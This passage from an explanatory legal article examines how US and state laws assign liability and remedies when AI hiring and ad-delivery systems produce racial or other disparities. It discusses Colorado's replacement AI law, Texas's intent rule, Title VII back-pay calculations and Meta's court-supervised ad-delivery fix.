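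The law also changes who pays in a discrimination case. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under existing state anti-discrimination laws, and the law divides fault between them. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, the applicant could generally collect $70,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the employer. If the employer could not pay its share, the applicant would probably lose that money, because the law does not expand the situations in which a plaintiff can collect the full award from one defendant. Developers and deployers also cannot use a contract to shift damages for their own discrimination onto each other.

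This provision is less clear about whether an applicant can sue a developer that the older laws did not reach. The words "may be held liable" suggest that the applicant can. A developer would reply that the law twice disclaims any new private right to sue, and that an applicant must first find an older provision that covers software companies. What the applicant must prove also depends on the older laws. Colorado courts have usually followed Title VII when interpreting the state's employment law. That practice favors impact claims, but SB 26-189 does not settle the point.

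Suppliers of general-purpose models have more protection. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The law also excludes conversational tools if their suppliers neither offer them for these decisions nor allow that use. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot whose terms forbid screening applicants, an applicant's claim is against the employer.

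### xAI v. Weiser

The AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the original law on April 9, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument resembles Scalia's in *Ricci*, but it is directed at a state law.

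All three parties agreed to pause enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The pause protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned injunction request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). HR Dive reports that xAI was to file that request, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a replacement law.

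The replacement law followed less than three weeks later. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless the case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In early October, Mills reported that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on draft rules for October 26. Pausing the attorney general's enforcement does not stop an applicant from suing under the state's older discrimination laws.

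Colorado has removed the duty that the Justice Department attacked, so the court may never rule on the equal protection argument in this case. But if courts accepted that argument and held that the Constitution forbids liability for unintended racial effects, the California, New Jersey and Illinois rules would be vulnerable for the same reason as Title VII. State law protects applicants if federal statutes or agency policy change, but it can't override a constitutional ruling.

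### Texas and the intent requirement

Texas, by contrast, requires intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. The attorney general could therefore use the 40% and 30% figures as evidence in an enforcement case, but would also need other evidence of intent.

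A message like the one imagined earlier, in which a manager welcomed the gap, could show intent. A manager who merely tolerated the gap would probably not have violated the Texas law. A developer also has a defense in Texas if it discovers a violation through its own testing. Texas and California therefore both give companies a reason to test, but a bad result helps a plaintiff much more in California.

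The Texas law applies directly to developers, but only the attorney general can enforce it. A rejected applicant can submit a complaint but cannot sue under this law, even with a message that proves intent. The applicant would have to use the message in a suit under another statute, such as Title VII or Section 1981.

The Texas AI law also affects ordinary discrimination cases less than its wording might suggest. It adds a separate prohibition and does not repeal Chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, which still allows disparate-impact suits against employers, with steps much like Title VII's.

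### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed several agencies to act against state AI laws. According to Tech Policy Press, the order called for a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement on when federal law overrides state laws requiring AI systems to alter truthful outputs, and for a recommendation to Congress on overriding conflicting state laws. The FTC proposed its statement in 2026 and took comments until July 31, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

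The FTC argues that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push developers to distort accurate results to avoid uneven ones. It reasons that a developer that did this without disclosing it, while advertising accuracy, would be deceiving customers, and that a state cannot require what federal law forbids. PPC Land notes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the argument depends on a direct conflict between state and federal law.

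Such a conflict would be hard to show if a developer could narrow the gap without losing accuracy, as with the alternative résumé model described earlier. A developer that traded some accuracy for a smaller gap could avoid deceiving its customers by telling them. The FTC's view may influence judges, but a policy statement cannot repeal a state law.

A bipartisan House draft bill released in June 2026 would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington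 block unsafe models*. Congress has enacted neither. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

If the House draft became law, Colorado's documentation duties for developers would be the most at risk of these state rules, since they concern how a company describes its product's training and limits. The California, New Jersey and Illinois rules apply mainly to the decision to reject someone, and a court could reasonably conclude that they do not target model development. The draft is therefore least likely to remove a rejected applicant's strongest state claims, which come from civil rights laws that predate the AI legislation.

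## What could a successful plaintiff receive?

The remedy depends on whether the plaintiff can prove intentional discrimination, so two applicants whom the same model rejected for the same reason can win very different amounts. Under Title VII, an applicant who proves disparate impact can get lost wages, the job and a court order against the practice. Compensation for distress and punitive damages require proof of intent.

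In 1991, Congress enacted 42 U.S.C. § 1981a, which allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for a practice "that is unlawful because of its disparate impact". Compensatory damages cover harms such as distress and future losses. Punitive damages also require malice or reckless indifference to the person's rights, and a plaintiff cannot win them from a public body. Compensatory and punitive damages together cannot exceed $50,000 per person if the defendant has 15 to 100 employees. The cap rises in steps to $300,000 for a defendant with more than 500.

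A developer liable as an agent would probably face the damages cap for its own number of employees. If an employer with 60 staff and a developer with 5,000 both discriminated on purpose, the applicant could win up to six times as much in these damages from the developer as from the employer.

### Back pay and its limits

Back pay falls outside the cap. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement provisions* for Title VII allow a court to order an employer to hire the applicant and pay lost wages, minus what the person earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable diligence. If the job paid $55,000 a year and the applicant earned $35,000 a year elsewhere for two years before the employer made an offer, the back pay is $40,000.

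These provisions apply when an employer has "intentionally engaged" in an unlawful practice. Courts have long required only that the employer meant to use the practice, whether or not it meant to discriminate, so the provisions also cover impact claims.

An applicant whom the employer refused for a lawful reason gets neither the job nor back pay. If race was a motivating factor but the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can declare a violation, issue an injunction and award some legal fees, but it can't award damages, back pay or the job. This limit would probably apply to the applicant whose score rises only from 60 to 63 under a white-sounding name when the cutoff is 70.

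The Eighth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Dial Corporation* (2006) shows how much the remedy for disparate impact can be worth. Dial required applicants at an Iowa sausage plant to lift and carry a 35-pound bar for seven minutes. Men passed 97% of the time and women 38%. The EEOC sued on behalf of 54 women. For intentional discrimination, the jury awarded a total of $30,003 to the nine women who testified, and no punitive damages. For disparate impact, the judge awarded individual women between $920 and $120,236 in back pay, plus health benefits.

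Dial argued that the 24 women who could not finish the test deserved nothing. The appeals court disagreed, because the test was harder than the job. Applicants averaged six lifts a minute, while workers averaged 1.25 and rested between lifts. A rejected applicant could similarly argue that a low score from a screening model is a poor reason to deny back pay if the score does not measure the ability to do the job.

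The jury found that the intentional discrimination began in April 2001. According to the EEOC, Dial must have known about the test's effect by then and kept using it anyway. The appeals court upheld the finding, relying partly on evidence that men received offers after evaluations similar to those of rejected women. A company that keeps using a model after a test shows a disparity therefore risks owing damages as well as back pay.

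### Remedies under other laws

| Law | Without proof of intent | With proof of intent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Back pay, hiring, injunction | Also compensatory and punitive damages | $50,000 to $300,000 per person on the additional damages |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Back pay, hiring, injunction | The same | Back pay can double if the violation was willful; no damages for distress |
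| Section 1981 | No claim | Back pay, injunction, compensatory and punitive damages | No cap |
| Fair Housing Act | Actual damages, injunction | Also punitive damages | No cap in private suits |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Actual damages and injunction, if courts still allow the claim | Also punitive damages | Punitive damages up to $10,000 for one person; a separate cap for classes |
| California's employment statute | Lost pay, injunction and probably other compensatory damages | Also punitive damages | No cap |

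Section 1981 covers only race, but it has no damages cap, according to SHRM, a human resources association. If a developer deliberately marks down both women and Black applicants, a Black man can sue for uncapped damages, but a white woman's damages under Title VII would be capped. Mobley could recover back pay on his age claim, but no damages for the distress of 100 rejections.

Title VII also lets a court order the defendant to pay a winning plaintiff's lawyers and experts. In an AI case, an expert's tests of a model could easily cost more than the applicant's lost wages.

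### How courts turn a gap into money

Back pay is simple to calculate when a court knows who would have gotten the job. Suppose instead that a class of applicants wins an impact claim against the employer with the résumé model, using only group figures. If Black and white applicants were equally qualified, the model advanced 500 too few Black applicants. The employer hires one in ten of the people it advances, so Black applicants lost 50 jobs. At $40,000 each, the lost pay is $2 million.

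Nobody knows which of the 3,500 rejected Black applicants would have gotten the 50 jobs. Each had about a 1.4% chance of being hired, so none could show that they would probably have been hired. If a court required that proof from each person, the employer would pay nothing, even though 50 people had missed out on jobs. Courts therefore sometimes calculate the total loss and divide it among the class, which here gives each person about $571.

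That figure is also each person's expected loss, 1.4% of $40,000. Nobody receives the right amount, since 50 people receive far too little and 3,450 are paid for jobs they would never have had. But the employer pays for the whole loss. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (N.D. Ill. 1987), the judge called this method "no more than a surrogate" for what people would recover if the court could readily identify the victims.

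The estimate of 50 lost jobs is right only if the employer would have hired more people had more advanced. The employer's lawyers might dispute the total by arguing that it had only 350 jobs to fill and that Black applicants got 150 of them. With equal selection rates, Black applicants would have gotten 175, so the shortfall would be 25 jobs, the total would be $1 million, and each person's share would be $286.

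Suppose one applicant sues alone and proves with a counterfactual test that a white-sounding name would have gotten them through the screen. That proves they were one of the 500, but they still had only a one-in-ten chance of being hired. Some courts have awarded pay in proportion to such a chance, which would be $4,000 here. If interview records or the employer's other hires show that the applicant would have gotten the job, the award is the full $40,000. Proving discriminatory purpose would add damages for distress.

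In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court made it harder to award back pay by formula. It rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the average to everyone else, and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each person's eligibility. A court can still use group figures to set total back pay, but the employer must have a chance to show that it would have rejected a particular person anyway.

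### The New York firefighters

New York City's fire department went through this process over two written exams that it used to hire firefighters. In *United States of America v. The City of New York* (2012), Judge Nicholas Garaufis of the Eastern District of New York explained how the number of lost jobs was estimated from the disparities. On the earlier exam, Black candidates passed at 67% of the rate for white candidates. The government's expert calculated that this gap had eliminated 519 Black candidates, and that about 114 of them would have become firefighters if they had completed the remaining steps at the same rate as those who passed.

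The 519 were about 75% of the Black candidates who failed, so the probability that a failing Black candidate would have passed without the disparity was well above one half. The probability that they would have got a job without it, but didn't, was only about 16%. Even with a gap this large, few people could have proved an individual loss from the group figures.

Across both exams, the shortfall for Black and Hispanic candidates was 293 jobs. Any Black or Hispanic candidate who had taken an exam and not been hired could claim a share of the money, unless the city proved a lawful reason for not hiring them. This applied a version of the *Teamsters* presumption to a disparate-impact case. The judge limited priority hiring to 293 people who still met the job's requirements, and gave them the seniority they would have had if hired originally.

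The court put gross lost wages at $128,696,803, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Sets $128 Million Aggregate Back Pay Damages*, and let the city try to reduce that by proving what people had earned elsewhere. Under a proposed 2014 settlement, the city agreed to pay about $99 million to 1,470 claimants, an average of about $67,000 each, according to the department. The shares were much larger than $571 because the exams had lowered each person's chance of getting a job, the losses had built up for years, and the city was paying only eligible people who had filed claims.

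Garaufis had also found that the city intentionally discriminated against Black applicants, so he planned to let them, but not the Hispanic claimants, seek damages for noneconomic harm. In 2013, the Second Circuit overturned the finding of intent and ordered a new trial on that claim, but it left most of the other remedies in place. The city agreed to settle the intent claim separately.

### Orders to change the model

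Paying applicants does not fix the software, but an injunction can require a company to stop using a model, retrain it, remove an input or report the model's results to a monitor. The possible orders depend on the defendant. A judge cannot order a developer to give Mobley a job at another company, but can order it to change the model for every employer that uses it.

The right court order depends on why the gap exists. If the résumé model deducts three points for Black-sounding names, the developer can remove names before scoring, but the order should also require a new test in case other inputs act as proxies for race. If the model learned from biased recruiters, the developer could retrain it on a better measure of job performance. An order to withdraw the model is easier to enforce, but it may return the decision to the biased recruiters.

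A monitor can catch problems that appear later, such as those caused by a model update or a change in the applicant pool. To make this possible, the order has to give the monitor access to selection rates by group, which the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to obtain.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The best-documented court-supervised change to an algorithm followed the federal government's June 2022 suit against Meta. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the government alleged that Facebook's software disproportionately showed ads for homes in mostly Black ZIP codes to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white ZIP codes to white users. It accused Meta of intentional discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

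The parties filed a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and to build a new system to reduce disparities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. Meta also paid the government a civil penalty of about $115,000. The settlement gave nothing to individual users who had missed ads, and identifying them would have been very hard.

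The new software, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who have seen an ad with those eligible to see it (Meta, 2023). Suppose 30% of an ad's eligible audience is Black, but Black users account for only 20% of its first views. The system shifts delivery to bring the two figures closer together. It corrects the skew that Meta's own software adds, without changing the audience the advertiser chose.

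The Justice Department and Meta agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, with court oversight until June 27, 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*). They also chose an outside reviewer to check compliance (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The system covers only ads that advertisers themselves label as belonging to one of these categories (Ebadolahi 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

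The system reduced disparities, but its benefit to users is less clear. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced the number of people an ad reached for a given budget. They also criticized the settlement for counting views instead of people, and for letting Meta close a gap by showing an ad less to the favored group. A court that set a similar target for a résumé model would have to guard against the same outcome, because an employer could raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 1 by advancing fewer white applicants and no more Black ones.

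### Is adjusting the results itself discrimination?

Meta's system changes who sees an ad because of the racial makeup of the ad's audience so far. Critics can fairly object that this treats people differently by race, even though the purpose is to undo a disparity. The objection is stronger in hiring, where choosing one applicant may mean rejecting another.

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. If the model counts as an employment test, an employer could not add three points to every Black applicant's score to offset the deduction for names. A judge may have slightly more freedom, because the 1991 Act's amendments do not affect court-ordered remedies that are "in accordance with the law".

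Other race-conscious corrections come under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven threw out its firefighters' exam results. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that an employer may take a race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. He rejected a stricter rule requiring an actual violation, which would have discouraged employers from fixing problems voluntarily, and a looser one requiring only a good-faith belief, which he feared would push employers toward quotas.

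That requires evidence on every part of the claim, not only the disparity. New Haven's disparity was large enough to expose it to a lawsuit, but the company that wrote the exams had based them on interviews and observations of the city's fire officers, so the Court saw no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job. Nor had the city shown that an equally valid alternative was available. The employer with the résumé model would be in New Haven's position if its only evidence were the 0.75 ratio. It would be much safer if a study showed that the scores did not predict performance, or if it had tested the alternative that advances 38% of white and 35% of Black applicants and found it just as accurate.

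*Ricci* may not apply to every correction. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests two narrower readings. One relies on Kennedy's statement that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to all races. Under the other, the harm in *Ricci* was upsetting the expectations of people who had already taken the exam. On either reading, canceling the 2,000 white applicants' places would be risky, but switching to a fairer model for the next job opening would probably be lawful.

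*Race-Aware Algorithms* goes further, arguing that many corrections are not disparate treatment. Collecting more representative data, or choosing a better measure of a good employee, does not favor one applicant over another. Because different models can perform a task about equally well (model multiplicity), applicants who would have done better under the old model can't necessarily claim they were entitled to it. The argument is strongest for changes to how a developer builds a model, and weakest for a system like Meta's that keeps adjusting results toward a demographic target.

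A court that orders a correction should therefore start with the cause of the disparity. Removing a useless input helps every applicant it wrongly marked down, whatever their race. This remedy is also the least vulnerable to the Justice Department's constitutional objections to disparate-impact liability.

### Who pays when both companies are liable

An applicant who wins against both the employer and the developer can collect the lost pay only once. How the companies divide the cost depends mostly on their contract. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer that has paid for a Title VII violation has no federal right to make another responsible party contribute. An employer that wants the developer to share the cost needs an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the employer's losses.

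Existing contracts may not help employers. Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, argue that indemnity clauses written before *Mobley* almost certainly do not address a developer's liability as an agent. They advise employers to negotiate for audit rights and promises about bias testing. Any cap on the developer's liability also matters. If the cap is one year's fees of $60,000, an employer that owes the class $2 million still pays $1.94 million itself.

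A developer may also ask its customers to indemnify it, since they choose the cutoffs and job requirements. The developer's total liability could be much larger than any one employer's. If 200 employers used the résumé model with the same results, their combined back pay would be $400 million. A developer held liable for all of it would have to try to recover the money from 200 customers under 200 contracts.

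Courts might refuse to enforce some indemnities. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let an apartment company pass the whole cost of a disability-access case on to its architect, because that would have weakened the company's incentive to obey the law. A court could object for the same reason if an employer tried to make a developer pay for all of the employer's discrimination. Colorado's new law prohibits such terms altogether.
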